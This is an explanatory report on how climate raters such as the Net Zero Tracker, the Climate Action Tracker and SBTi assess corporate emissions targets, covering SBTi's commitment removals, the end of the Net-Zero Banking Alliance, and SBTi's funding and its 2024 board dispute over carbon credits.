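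Anyone can repeat this method using the same documents. Its weakness is that a company with a good but unpublished plan looks the same as one with no plan. The Tracker can defend this by arguing that a company that makes a public promise should also publish the details.

For companies with a net-zero target, the Tracker also applies seven minimum integrity criteria, and a company has to meet all of them. Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, give several examples of the features the Tracker considers when it judges integrity:

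- **An interim target.** A company that has promised net zero by 2050 should also have a nearer goal, so that it starts cutting now.
- **A plan.** The company should have set out how it means to reach the target.
- **Coverage of all emissions.** If Ashby promised net zero for Scopes 1 and 2 alone, it would leave out 90% of its emissions.
- **Transparency about carbon credits.** Without it, nobody can tell how much of the target the company will meet through its own cuts.
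- **Regular progress reports.** These let outsiders notice a missed target before the final year.

Most of these points are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has an interim target, so volunteers can settle them by reading. This keeps the results consistent across nearly 2,000 companies. It also limits what the Tracker can find out, because a company can meet the requirement to have a plan by publishing one that won't work.

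In 2025, 90 of the 1,245 companies with net-zero targets (7%) met all the minimum requirements. The share rose to 11% in 2026, or about 137 companies. Over the same year, the share with implementation plans rose from 69% to 78%, according to Net Zero Tracker. That is roughly 970 companies, of which about one in seven meets all the minimum requirements.

The gap looks worse than it would if companies could fail a criterion or two and still pass. Suppose 73% of companies met each of the seven criteria, and that meeting one had no bearing on meeting another. The share meeting all seven would be:

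0.73⁷ ≈ 0.11

A rate of 68% on each of the seven criteria would give the 7% seen in 2025. This is only a rough guide, because the real rates differ between criteria and a company that does well on one is more likely to do well on others. Still, the rise from 7% to 11% could come from modest improvements on every criterion, and most companies may meet most of the criteria even if few meet all seven.

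Some gaps are large however they are interpreted. Straub and colleagues found that more than a quarter of companies planned to use carbon removals, such as tree planting, but only 4% had a separate target for them. If Ashby relied on removals without saying how much, a reader couldn't tell whether it planned to cut its emissions by 90% or by 40% before reaching net zero.

### Targets that change quietly

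Between 2025 and 2026, 92% of the governments and companies in the Net Zero Tracker's database kept the same or a similar target status. This figure misses a good deal, because a company can weaken its target without dropping it. The Tracker therefore published its first back-tracking analysis in 2026, covering changes to the long-term and interim targets of the 50 largest listed companies. Its researchers looked for weaker milestones, narrower coverage of emissions, and firm commitments reworded as aspirations.

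They found more companies weakening or dropping targets than strengthening them. Most of the negative changes had happened since 2024, especially among financial institutions and oil and gas companies.

A 2025 review by the accounting firm PwC, cited by Straub and colleagues, found that nearly 85% of firms reporting to CDP had kept or strengthened their targets. This is compatible with the result for the largest 50 companies, since most companies may have left their targets alone while those that made changes mostly weakened them. The samples also differ. Companies that answer CDP's questionnaire are probably more committed than average, while the largest 50 include industries where targets have come under particular pressure.

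*Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes how the bank HSBC quietly weakened a climate pledge. HSBC had promised net-zero emissions from its operations, travel and supply chain by 2030. It replaced this with a 40% cut by that year and moved the net-zero date to 2050. The bank made the change on a web page and described the target as "revisited". A simple count of companies with net-zero targets would include HSBC both before and after the change, so it would not show that the pledge had weakened.

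Small changes in a percentage can also matter more than they seem to. Volvo lowered its 2030 target from a 75% cut to a range of 65–75%, which it called an adjustment. The new target allows up to 35% of its baseline emissions to remain instead of 25%, an increase of 40%.

Tatlow, who leads the Tracker's data work, presents six such cases, some of which seem quieter than others. Volvo announced its change in a press release. Shell put its weaker target in small print on page 49 of a report, though it printed the earlier target for comparison. Wells Fargo's case looks worse, because readers had to open a dropdown menu on an obscure web page to learn that the bank had dropped its Scope 3 targets. The six cases show how companies disclose such changes, but not how common each method is.

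Catching these changes requires keeping old versions of a company's documents and comparing them line by line. This makes the Tracker's historical record valuable, but Green warns that it needs careful reading. Early work with the dataset suggests that apparent back-tracking sometimes reflects a new definition or a corrected record. If a volunteer had wrongly recorded Ashby's target as covering Scope 3, the correction would look like a narrower promise. The 2026 analysis is best read as a list of changes that need explaining. The Tracker plans to release a tool in early 2027 for following such changes.

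Tatlow proposes that companies keep earlier targets online, explain in plain language what has changed and why, and give a change the same prominence as the original announcement. Companies could still weaken their targets, but outsiders would be able to notice without the work of hundreds of volunteers.

### How the Climate Action Tracker rates governments

The Climate Action Tracker, which rates governments, goes further than any of the company trackers by estimating what a pledge would do to emissions. *Climate Action Tracker's Warming Projections Global Update (2026)* compares four scenarios for 2100. Current policies lead to 2.7°C of warming. If governments also met their 2030 and 2035 targets, warming would be 2.6°C. Meeting their binding long-term targets as well would lower it to 2.1°C, and meeting every announced target would lower it to 1.9°C.

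Most of the difference between the first and last figures comes from promises for after 2035, which are the hardest to check now. The analysts also allow for targets that are too easy. If current policies would already take a country below its 2030 or 2035 target, they use the emissions expected under those policies, because the target would overstate them.

The Climate Action Tracker also rates individual governments. Under the method it adopted in 2021, analysts rate a country's policies and its 2030 target separately. They compare both with modelled estimates of what the country could achieve within its borders and with its fair share of the global effort. For richer countries, they also consider the money provided to poorer ones. The overall rating is one of five grades, from "critically insufficient" to "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible". A rich country with a sensible plan for its own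 power stations could still get a poor grade because the analysts think it owes more to other countries.

People can reasonably disagree about a country's fair share. Because the Climate Action Tracker shows its judgements separately, a reader who rejects its view of fairness can still use its estimate of where current policies lead. Readers can't set aside one judgement and keep the others when a company gets only a single letter.

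### Reading one company closely

Carbon Market Watch's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) rates companies on transparency and integrity. Transparency is how fully a company publishes the information people need to understand its approach, and integrity is how sound that approach is.

A company can be transparent about a weak strategy. Ashby, for example, could state openly that it will keep its gas furnaces and buy cheap carbon credits. If it instead announces only that it will become "climate neutral", researchers have little basis for judging its strategy. Companies shouldn't gain from withholding details, so a rating of integrity has to depend partly on transparency.

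The 2025 edition covered technology, fast fashion, food and farming, and car manufacturing. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* lists H&M Group, Stellantis and Apple among the few companies rated "moderate". "Moderate" is below "reasonable", which Carbon Market Watch treats as the middle grade.

NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) also concludes that emission targets alone are no longer a good enough measure, because incomplete disclosure, data gaps and industry-specific accounting practices make it hard to know what a target means. If so, a tracker that records targets accurately may still be recording the wrong thing. It might be more useful to track electric cars' share of a carmaker's sales, or how many of a clothing company's suppliers have stopped burning coal.

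Close reading leaves more room for disagreement, though. Two experts could read the same strategy and disagree about whether it deserves "moderate" or "reasonable", whereas two volunteers at the Net Zero Tracker should agree on whether a company has an interim target. The Monitor helps by publishing its methodology so that others can repeat its assessments, but they still depend heavily on the reader's judgement. The project also couldn't cover 2,000 companies this way, even with NewClimate Institute drawing on 16 authors over four editions.

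### Do the raters disagree?

Raters can easily reach different verdicts. Another rater, the World Benchmarking Alliance (2026), is a non-profit that ranks large companies. It calls a company "Uncommitted" if it has no valid emissions target. A valid target must have a date no later than 2034, and the company must clearly disclose the base year, its emissions in that year and the cut it expects. The company must also show that the target covers at least 95% of its Scope 1 and 2 emissions or at least 40% of its Scope 3 emissions.

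A company whose only target is net zero by 2050 would therefore be "Uncommitted" here, but the Net Zero Tracker would count it as having a net-zero target. Both classifications would be correct for the same document because they are based on different definitions of a commitment.

Suppose Ashby were large enough for all five company raters to cover it. It has a validated near-term target but no net-zero target.

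| Rater | Main question | Likely verdict on Ashby |
|---|---|---|
| SBTi | Does the target meet the written criteria? | Validated |
| CDP | How well does the company disclose and manage its emissions? | Anything from D– to A, depending on its answers |
| Net Zero Tracker | Is there a net-zero target, and does it have the minimum features? | No net-zero target |
| World Benchmarking Alliance | Is there a well-documented target for 2034 or earlier? | A valid target |
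| Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor | Is the whole strategy open and sound? | Probably criticism for leaving out a third of Scope 3 |

An average of these verdicts would be meaningless because each answers a different question. Each might be correct, but a buyer who cares mainly about Ashby's furnaces would learn little from any of them.

SBTi validated H&M's target, but the Monitor rated the company's strategy only "moderate". These verdicts are compatible, because a company can choose a steep enough target and still have a patchy plan for reaching it. The Monitor also considers questions that SBTi leaves to others, such as whether the plan would work.

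SBTi and Hans of NewClimate Institute came closer to a true disagreement over Shein's 2030 target, because both were judging whether it was adequate. SBTi validated the target against its written criteria, while Hans criticised it based on how many tonnes of emissions it would allow. The tonnes matter more for warming, although SBTi could reply that it needs rules it can apply consistently to thousands of companies.

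Raters also disagree about what counts as a cut. Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed by 2030 to keep Paris Agreement alive* reports on an analysis of 51 of the world's largest companies, whose planned cuts were ambitious but fell short of the Paris goals. The researchers suggested that standalone renewable energy certificates, carbon removals and bioenergy undercut what companies claimed. Suppose Ashby buys certificates for all its electricity and reports zero Scope 2 emissions. One rater may accept the zero, while another, looking at the same figures, may object that Ashby's payments built no new wind farms.

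So most of the visible disagreement comes from raters asking different questions, which each rater can explain in a sentence. Disputes over accounting are harder to resolve. To settle whether a certificate reduced emissions, a rater would need evidence about what the power company would have built without the money from the certificate.

### How companies can answer a poor rating

Companies have six weeks after receiving their CDP scores to appeal, and CDP's scoring oversight team reviews each case. The team may re-examine the company's whole response, including parts the company didn't complain about, and its decision is final. CDP leaves companies off its public list of scores while their appeals are open, so a company can delay publication of a poor grade by appealing.

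A company's most useful reply to a tracker is usually to publish what was missing. If the Net Zero Tracker records no interim target for Ashby but Ashby has one, the company can put the target on its website, where volunteers and the public can find it. This works less well with the Monitor, whose researchers may have read everything and still be unconvinced. Ashby could then argue that its suppliers are slow or that the grid connection is late, and the researchers would have to decide how much of the delay was within Ashby's control.

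## What happens when a company misses its deadline or withdraws?

Until 2023, SBTi dropped companies from its public list if they promised a target but never submitted one. Since then, it has kept them on the list and marked their commitments as removed. Hundreds of companies, including some of the world's largest, have received this label for failing to submit a target, regardless of whether they cut their emissions.

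### Removal without a trace

*A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) compares the three versions of SBTi's policy on expired commitments. The first, from December 2018, gave companies 24 months to submit a target, but SBTi could waive the deadline for a company that showed good faith. The second, from April 2020, offered 12 more months to nearly every company that had already committed, and more still under "special circumstances". In both versions, SBTi assured companies that it would not announce a removal.

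Silent removal spared companies embarrassment, but it made the scheme look more successful than it was. If 100 companies commit, 60 set targets and SBTi deletes the other 40, the register shows 60 companies, all with targets. Kaspereit rebuilt the missing history from 1,379 copies of the register saved by the Internet Archive. He found that a researcher using a single copy could miss up to a quarter of the companies that had taken part. Some companies that disappeared from the register kept calling their targets "science-based" in their reports but avoided mentioning SBTi's approval.

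### The label

SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022) ended case-by-case extensions from 31 January 2023. A company still had 24 months to submit a target. If it missed the deadline or withdrew, SBTi would mark its entry "Commitment removed" at the next monthly update. The label would stay until SBTi approved a target from the company.

Ashby signed its commitment letter in March 2024 and submitted its target in February 2026, a month before the deadline. SBTi didn't approve the target until July, but a commitment stays active while a company that submitted on time waits for a decision. If Ashby's board had put off its decision until the spring, Ashby would have carried the label for months.

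When SBTi introduced the new rule, it gave companies whose 24 months had already run out a grace period until 31 July 2023. Any company could also ask to leave before 31 January 2023 and be removed without a mark, as under the old policy. It could not make another commitment afterwards, but it could still submit a target directly. Kaspereit sees no downside to leaving this way, yet in his data the number of companies missing from the near-term list without a mark rose only from 68 to 79 in February 2023. He wonders whether managers at the other companies weren't paying attention or overestimated their ability to set a target in time.

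When the grace period ended, SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023) described the label as "a major disincentive" to committing without acting. According to S&P Global, the companies that lost commitments that summer included Ireland's state-owned Electricity Supply Board and Jupiter Bach, a Danish wind turbine technology company. No banks or other financial firms were on the list, because SBTi had given them until at least April 2024.

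### The 239 companies

The largest single removal came on 7 March 2024. It followed the Business Ambition for 1.5°C campaign, which the UN Global Compact and its partners ran from June 2019 to October 2021, before the UN climate talks in Glasgow. The campaign recruited 1,045 companies with a combined market value of $23 trillion. Each company could promise either a near-term target in line with 1.5°C or a near-term target plus a net-zero target.

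Companies that chose net zero committed to a standard that didn't exist yet. SBTi published its Corporate Net-Zero Standard only in October 2021, as the campaign closed, so it gave these companies until 31 January 2024 to submit targets, 24 months after it began validating them against the standard.

According to SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024), the final report on the campaign, 590 of the companies it analysed had promised net-zero targets. Of these, 351 had set one or had one under review. SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of the other 239, or about 40%. About 60% of those 239 had a near-term target, which they kept. The remaining companies, roughly 96, had promised both kinds of target and set neither.

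SBTi emphasised a more favourable figure in its announcement: 84% of the 971 companies it analysed had set a science-based target or had one under review. According to the same report, 29% of the 971 lost a commitment. The two shares add up to more than 100% because a company with a near-term target and a lapsed net-zero commitment counts in both. SBTi also left about 75 companies out of the analysis, including some that had withdrawn silently before the label was introduced. Even if every one of those had failed, 78% of the original 1,045 would still have set or submitted a target, which is a good result for a voluntary campaign and much better than the result for net-zero targets.

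The share of companies that set targets varied widely by country. All 20 Finnish companies and all 11 Italian ones did, compared with 13 of 19 in India, 6 of 13 in China and 5 of 18 in Pakistan.

### Was Scope 3 to blame?

edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* gave the explanation that most readers probably remember. There is something to it, since many of the emissions in a net-zero target can be outside a company's control, like those from the power stations that supply Ashby's customers.

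The figure behind the headline comes from SBTi's survey of companies throughout the campaign, most of which had kept their promises. By coincidence, 239 companies answered, the same number as lost their net-zero commitments, but 84% of respondents had some kind of target. Asked what stood in the way of setting a net-zero target, 54% chose Scope 3 and 53% chose uncertainty about future technology.

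SBTi also collected answers from 62 companies that had missed their deadlines. *1.5°C Targets*, by the sustainability consultancy BSR, lists the three most common reasons: SBTi published its net-zero rules after the companies had committed, the companies doubted that the targets were feasible, and Scope 3 was hard. No more than a third of the 62 gave any one reason, so Scope 3 was one obstacle among several for the companies that actually failed to submit.

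The complaint about late rules is only partly fair, since companies had the standard for two years before the deadline. Food and farming businesses had a stronger case, because SBTi didn't publish its guidance on emissions from land until September 2022 and the GHG Protocol delayed its own until 2024, as edie's *Why are businesses struggling to verify their science-based net-zero targets?* explains. Yet 13 of the 14 food and staples retailers in the campaign set targets, so retailers, at least, could do so despite the delays.

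Several companies told SBTi that they had lost track of their commitments when staff left, and others didn't know about them until SBTi sent its final reminders. At least one updated its near-term target without realising that its net-zero commitment was about to expire. A company that had forgotten its commitment was probably not acting on it, which suggests that some of these commitments were not serious.

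The deadline seemed to prompt some companies to act. About 9% of those that had committed submitted their targets in the last three months before the deadline. SBTi thinks the threat of the label may have motivated them, but it was also sending far more reminders than usual, so nobody can separate the two effects.

### Microsoft's reply

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) removed the net-zero commitments of companies including Microsoft, Unilever, Procter & Gamble, Diageo and Marks & Spencer. In a short public statement, *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment*, Microsoft wrote that the removal "in no way impacts" its pursuit of goals it had set in 2020, which include becoming carbon negative (removing more carbon than it emits) by 2030. It added that it was still working with SBTi and still had a validated near-term target.

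All of this can be true, because SBTi's label has no effect on what a company does internally. But Microsoft did not explain why it had submitted no net-zero target or say whether it would submit one later. It had promised SBTi a target that outsiders could compare with a common standard, and it responded with its own goals instead.

Some companies complained to SBTi about the label and asked for exemptions, for instance because the responsible manager had left. Others wanted stricter treatment, including an anonymous company that told SBTi too many of its peers were talking about science-based targets that nobody had validated. A company that has done the work has good reason to want the label, since without it customers may not notice the difference between that company and those that haven't.

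### A year later

Of the companies that missed their deadlines and answered SBTi's questions, 92% said they still intended to submit targets. But most companies that lost net-zero commitments didn't submit targets within the following year. RECCESSARY's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice* reports that the news outlet Trellis checked all 239 of these companies and found that SBTi had since validated net-zero targets for only 17, or 7%. Others may have been waiting for a decision, but most still carried the label.

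Trellis contacted ten of the companies and got meaningful answers from three. Unilever said it still aimed for net zero by 2039 but was following the definition used by the UN's climate science panel. It didn't explain how that definition differs from SBTi's. Carrefour had gone to another validator, the ACT initiative led by the World Benchmarking Alliance. RECCESSARY notes that Carrefour's net-zero commitment might not have passed SBTi's review, because it left out supply chain emissions.

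Others could point to The Climate Pledge, a promise to reach net zero by 2040 that Amazon launched and Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and Unilever have joined. The pledge is voluntary, has no formal standard behind it, and doesn't cap the use of carbon credits. Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart were also watching how SBTi would revise its rules.

Waiting made some sense while SBTi was rewriting its standard, since a company that went ahead might have had to do the work twice. But these cases show why the label put limited pressure on large companies. A company could keep its own goals, choose an easier scheme or wait for the rules to change, and describe any of these as continued commitment.

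### How many commitments has SBTi removed?

SBTi's dashboard gives totals for validated targets and active commitments but not for removed ones. Kaspereit counted 333 removed near-term commitments and 296 removed long-term ones in September 2024, among companies for which he could find revenue data. Adding the two counts would count some companies twice.

By a rough estimate, at most about 1,900 companies had only a removed commitment on SBTi's dashboard in late 2026. This is the difference between the 16,018 records of every kind on the dashboard in late November and the 14,079 companies that SBTi listed with targets or commitments in late August. The estimate assumes that each record represents one company and that the August total excludes companies with only a removed commitment. The real number is probably lower because new companies joined in those three months. The estimate also leaves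 out companies like Microsoft, which lost one commitment but kept a validated target. An exact total would require counting entries in SBTi's downloadable spreadsheet.

Large companies make up a disproportionate share of those that lost a commitment. By September 2024, companies worth $6.7 trillion had lost one. They accounted for about 12% of the market value of all companies that had ever joined, but a considerably smaller share of the number of companies. Kaspereit suggests that small firms may be more likely to skip the commitment stage and submit a target directly, which leaves them with no deadline to miss.

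### The statuses introduced in 2026

SBTi set 24 September 2026 as the date its Commitment and Target Status Document would replace the 2022 policy. By late November the dashboard was using the new terms, which fall into three groups.

| Status | What puts a company there |
|---|---|
| Commitment to Set Targets | It has publicly committed to setting a target |
| Commitment Removed | It let its commitment expire, or withdrew it |
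| Validated Targets | SBTi has approved its targets |

Subcategories within each group show where a company is in the cycle, and SBTi also publishes the reason for an extension or removal. MEDSERVICE PLUS, the Kazakh company with an empty commitment from July 2025, now appears under "Commitment to Set Targets". If the usual 24-month limit applies, it has until July 2027.

The main change affects companies that already have validated targets, whose status can now change if they fail to submit new targets required by the five-year review. *Forging the Next Chapter* (Smith, 2025) gives the example of a company whose targets SBTi published in March 2021, which has until the end of March 2027 to submit any new ones.

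SBTi has left itself more discretion here than it did for commitments in 2022. A company that wants to use a forthcoming standard can ask for up to 18 more months. In Smith's example, that would extend the deadline to September 2028, seven and a half years after the original approval. SBTi decides these requests case by case, a practice it had abolished for commitments. In August 2026 it also dropped a status change planned for halfway through the review year, so a company's status now depends only on the final deadline. The longer timetable may produce better targets, but the register will be slower to show which companies have fallen behind.

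### A penalty for not submitting

Suppose one of Ashby's competitors also commits in March 2024, replaces its furnaces and halves its emissions by 2028, but never sends SBTi a target. SBTi marks it "Commitment Removed". Even if Ashby's emissions rise every year, it keeps its "Validated Targets" status at least until its 2031 review, which concerns the target itself. A third kettle maker that never made a commitment has no mark against it.

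The label helps direct readers' attention to validated targets instead of commitments, as SBTi intended. SBTi never presented it as a test of emissions. The label was also easy to apply, since SBTi knows whether a company has submitted a target and can apply the label on a set date. Deciding whether a company has met a target is harder because it requires emissions data for two different years, a check on those data, and a rule about how large a shortfall is acceptable.

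Under Version 2.0, the End-of-cycle Assessment will make a company's place in the scheme depend partly on its emissions, but this will take years to have any effect. A company that submits in February 2027 with data for 2026 would have a target for 2031, and its assessment could run until the end of 2032.

SBTi also considered requiring companies to announce a net-zero commitment or ambition before validation. It settled for requiring approval at the company's highest level of governance, according to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. This means fewer empty announcements, but also gives outsiders fewer promises to hold a company to.

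### When companies leave

A label puts pressure only on companies that mind having it. In 2023, Standard Chartered, HSBC, ABN Amro and BNP Paribas withdrew their commitments to SBTi. Kaspereit cites press reports that they gave similar reasons, such as that the targets would stop them from financing fossil fuels that were still needed. More recently, the reinsurer Swiss Re and the chemicals company Ems-Chemie left the scheme (Südostschweiz, *Ems-Chemie und weitere Schweizer Firmen geben wissenschaftliche Klimaziele auf*, 2026). SBTi can absorb such losses because thousands of companies remain and the total is still growing.

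The Net-Zero Banking Alliance ceased operations after members withdrew. This UN-backed group, launched in 2021, asked banks to bring their lending and investments in line with net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Banks in the United States began leaving in December 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the departures spread to Canada and beyond. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

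The alliance responded in April 2025 with guidance that gave banks more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). Other prominent banks left anyway. Looser rules might have kept banks that found their targets too hard to meet, but they did little for those worried about antitrust claims, because the lawmakers objected to membership itself.

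On 27 August 2025, the alliance's steering group asked the remaining members to vote on ending membership and turning its guidance into a framework that any bank could use. The alliance presented this as the best way to keep supporting banks (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2025). *Zeroing Out* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that it suspended its activities during the vote. The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Its guidance stayed online, and a spokesperson told ESG Dive (2025) that banks would spend the next six to 12 months exploring how to continue the work.

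When a company withdraws, SBTi can keep its entry on the register and mark it as withdrawn. A membership group has less leverage, because expulsion doesn't punish a bank that wants to leave. The alliance also needed members to exist, so each departure weakened its position with the remaining banks.

Banks could leave the alliance without dropping their targets. Nordea, still a member when the vote began, said that it would keep its goal of net zero by 2050 and its interim targets. But the TPI Centre at the London School of Economics assessed 36 of the world's largest banks in 2026 and found that they had reduced their climate ambition overall in the past three years, with some cancelling targets outright. None had set a new target for 2030 that year, according to Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026). The three-year period began before the first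 departures, so the alliance's collapse can't explain the whole decline. The TPI Centre could still record the decline after the alliance had gone because it assesses banks whether or not they belong to an alliance.

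## How independent are the checkers?

SBTi earns fees from the companies whose targets it checks, so it can survive losing a few large ones, but not most of them. CDP also charges companies that it grades. The trackers don't charge the companies they rate. They rely on grants, which makes them answerable to donors instead.

### Who pays SBTi

SBTi's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024) covers the organization's first accounting period as a separate charity, from June 2023 to December 2024. SBTi's income in that period was $28.6 million. Validation fees brought in $7.0 million, or 25%, although the subsidiary that charges them, SBTi Services, only began trading in July 2024. Another $0.8 million came from grants for particular projects, and the remaining $20.8 million was core funding, which SBTi describes on its website as money from foundations.

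About half of that core funding originally came from companies. CDP collected the validation fees before SBTi became independent, and when the two separated it agreed to transfer $10.3 million to SBTi, some of it in instalments until 2028. CDP's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) states that this donation came from the surplus on those fees. If the transfer counts as fee income, companies supplied about 60% of SBTi's money in the period instead of 25%. The other $10.5 million of core funding apparently came from the IKEA Foundation, a charity linked to the furniture retailer, since the accounts list no other core funder.

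The transfer won't happen again, but fees will probably remain important. At the pace of late 2024, they would bring in $14 million a year. SBTi says it charges them to recover the cost of running and improving the validation service, but they are also helping to pay for the people who write the standards. In its first six months, SBTi's subsidiary, SBTi Services, spent $2.6 million and made a profit of $4.4 million. SBTi warns that the period contained unusual items, so that margin may not last. Its risk register lists reliance on the subsidiary's profits as a funding risk, alongside reliance on donors.

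Some of SBTi's past donors were companies it might have to judge. Amazon gave core funding, while the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, the cement maker LafargeHolcim and Danone paid for projects. SBTi uses project money to write guidance for particular industries or update its standards. It doesn't say which projects these companies paid for, but a steelmaker that helped fund steel guidance would have a much larger conflict of interest than one paying for a review of its own target. None of the three funders that SBTi listed in March 2025 was a company.

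### Who pays CDP and the trackers

CDP's income in the year to March 2025 was £60.5 million.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from foundations and governments | £24.1m | 40% |
| Payments from CDP's sister bodies in North America and Europe | £11.4m | 19% |
| Fees from organisations that disclose | £7.4m | 12% |
| Corporate memberships and partnerships | £7.2m | 12% |
| SBTi validation fees, before the separation | £4.0m | 7% |
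| Sponsorship and other services | £2.7m | 4% |
| Data partnerships | £2.5m | 4% |
| Investor memberships | £0.7m | 1% |

Disclosure fees and corporate memberships together make up almost a quarter of the total. Companies probably contribute a larger share than that, because the sister bodies also sell them services. CDP sends many of its requests on behalf of investors, who pay very little.

CDP wants to earn more from its customers. Its income from disclosure fees rose by 41% in a year, and its strategy puts "the discloser at the heart of our work". Some of this is ordinary good service. For example, CDP needed to fix its new reporting website after it malfunctioned in 2024 and fewer customers renewed. But a company may be just as unhappy about a C grade, and it can cancel its membership for either reason. One of CDP's large donors, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF), also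 has a representative on its board of trustees.

The trackers avoid this problem with companies but have a smaller version of it with donors. The German government gives the Climate Action Tracker an average of about €1 million a year, and the tracker rates the EU, which includes Germany. The foundations that support the Net Zero Tracker have no emissions targets for its volunteers to assess, but they can choose which questions to fund.

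### Does it help to separate validation from the standard?

Suppose Ashby pays its fee and an examiner thinks its target is too weak. SBTi has little reason to approve the target, because Ashby is one of more than 12,000 companies and buyers would stop trusting the validation if they heard that SBTi approved every target.

SBTi has a stronger financial interest in how strict the rules are. If a new rule drove away a fifth of its paying companies, SBTi would lose about $2.8 million a year at the late-2024 pace. If the people drafting the rule knew roughly how many companies would leave, that could influence them even if nobody offered a bribe or asked for a favour.

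SBTi's remedy is to split the work between its charity, which writes the standards, and SBTi Services, which checks targets against them. Under a procedure adopted in December 2023, the charity's staff draft a standard, its independent Technical Council reviews and approves it, and its board of trustees then decides whether to adopt it. SBTi also says that income from companies does not influence decisions about their targets.

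This protects individual decisions fairly well, because an examiner who wants to please Ashby can't change the rule. It protects the rules themselves less well. The separation covers staff but not money, since the charity owns all of SBTi Services and can receive its profits.

*Governing Climate Credibility* (McGivern, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviews SBTi and four other standard setters. It credits them with keeping fundraising structurally separate from technical work, but finds that they mostly lack formal ways to evaluate their boards, and that at several of them outsiders struggled to trace how comments and evidence had shaped the final rules. These criticisms seem fair, but the field is small. The researchers work at Oxford Net Zero, one of the Net Zero Tracker's partners, and the IKEA Foundation, SBTi's main donor, paid for the review and gave guidance throughout.

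Complete separation would also cause problems. Version 2.0 allows validation bodies other than SBTi Services. If Ashby could choose among several, each would have a reason to be known as lenient. Charging the investors who use the information would remove the conflict of interest that comes from charging companies, but CDP's £0.7 million from investor memberships suggests that investors aren't used to paying much.

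### The 2024 dispute over carbon credits

SBTi's board tested these arrangements about four months after approving them, in a dispute over environmental attribute certificates. These are tradable certificates that include carbon credits and certificates for products such as clean electricity. In September 2023 SBTi had asked for evidence on whether the certificates work, and its staff were still assessing the more than 400 submissions the following spring.

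In March 2024 the Bezos Earth Fund and CIFF hosted a meeting in London on emissions accounting. The Earth Fund, which Amazon's founder set up with a $10 billion pledge, was one of SBTi's two main funders and supported a larger market for carbon credits. Bloomberg's *Inside the Controversy That's Divided the Carbon Offsets Market* cites unnamed people familiar with the meeting, who said that speaker after speaker called SBTi's position a barrier to the market and that several people pressed its two representatives to relax it. The organisers did not at first invite non-profits that favoured strict rules, but added them later. The Earth Fund said the room was small and it fitted in as many people as it could.

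On 9 April SBTi's board stated that SBTi "has decided to extend" the use of the certificates to Scope 3 emissions. It promised limits and consultation, with a first draft of the rules by July. Version 1 requires Ashby to cut its Scope 3 emissions by 75,000 tonnes. If credits had counted without limit, Ashby could have bought 75,000 of them without changing its steel suppliers or its kettles. The board never said how much of a target it would let companies meet this way.

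The board argued that certificates could speed up progress while companies worked to eliminate emissions at their source. Other supporters wanted company money to go to forests and projects in poorer countries, which is a serious argument if the credits represent real cuts. Robert Höglund, a member of SBTi's technical advisory group, told Bloomberg that credits would make it much easier for companies to avoid the hard work of changing their supply chains. The Guardian's *Why climate experts are wary of the Bezos Earth Fund* (2024) cites one projection that the change would be worth $19 billion or more to the credit market, which Bloomberg valued at $2 billion at the time.

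SBTi's staff protested within days. In a letter published in Trellis' *Read the leaked protest letter from SBTi staff* (2024), they wrote that the board had neither told nor consulted them or the Technical Council, and had no authority to make such a decision alone. They also called on the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and board members to resign. According to IATP, an American farm and trade policy institute, 31 of SBTi's scientific and technical advisers asked the board to retract the statement, saying that the Scope 3 plan shown to the technical group in February had not included credits. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Board's statement on carbon credits is not grounded in science* (2024) sided with the staff.

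The board retreated in two steps. On 12 April it clarified that no standard had changed and that any change would go through the full procedure. On 19 April SBTi called the original statement a "strategic steer" and regretted that it had been "open to misinterpretation". In a reply to Bloomberg in May, SBTi defended the board's right to give such a steer.

The staff were right about the procedure, whatever the merits of credits. A board can reasonably tell its staff what to investigate, but "has decided to extend" is hard to read as that kind of instruction, and the board published it before anyone had finished assessing the evidence.

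The Bezos Earth Fund gave SBTi an $18 million grant in 2021 and gave at least $45 million to carbon market initiatives. Iván Duque, a former president of Colombia and a fellow of the fund, was on SBTi's board. Juliette de Grandpré, an SBTi adviser who worked at NewClimate Institute, told the Guardian that it was hard not to see a link between the London meeting and the board's statement. The fund replied that it did not sit on the board, did not make SBTi's decisions and was not involved in the statement. It also said that board members had supported carbon markets before the statement.

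The evidence that the fund influenced SBTi's board is circumstantial, and the payment dates weaken it a little. According to ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends funding for Science Based Targets Initiative*, SBTi received the last grant payment in November 2023, so by April the fund had no payment left to withhold. SBTi could still have hoped for another grant, though it says it didn't ask for one. Weston, in *Jeff Bezos fund ends support for climate group*, reports the end of the funding in the context of fears that American billionaires were giving way to President Trump. The board may simply have agreed with the fund about credits, but a funder can also influence a field without giving instructions, by helping to fill it with people who share its views.

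**What happened to the proposal.** Amaral announced on 2 July 2024 that he would step down at the end of the month. Bloomberg (2024) reported that SBTi gave personal reasons, and its chief legal officer took over temporarily. SBTi published four technical papers on 30 July. According to Linklaters' *SBTi decision on use of carbon offsets to tackle Scope 3 emissions* (2024), the papers cited studies in which various types of credit had failed to deliver the promised cuts, and described "clear risks" in using credits for offsetting. SBTi called the findings mixed and continued its research.

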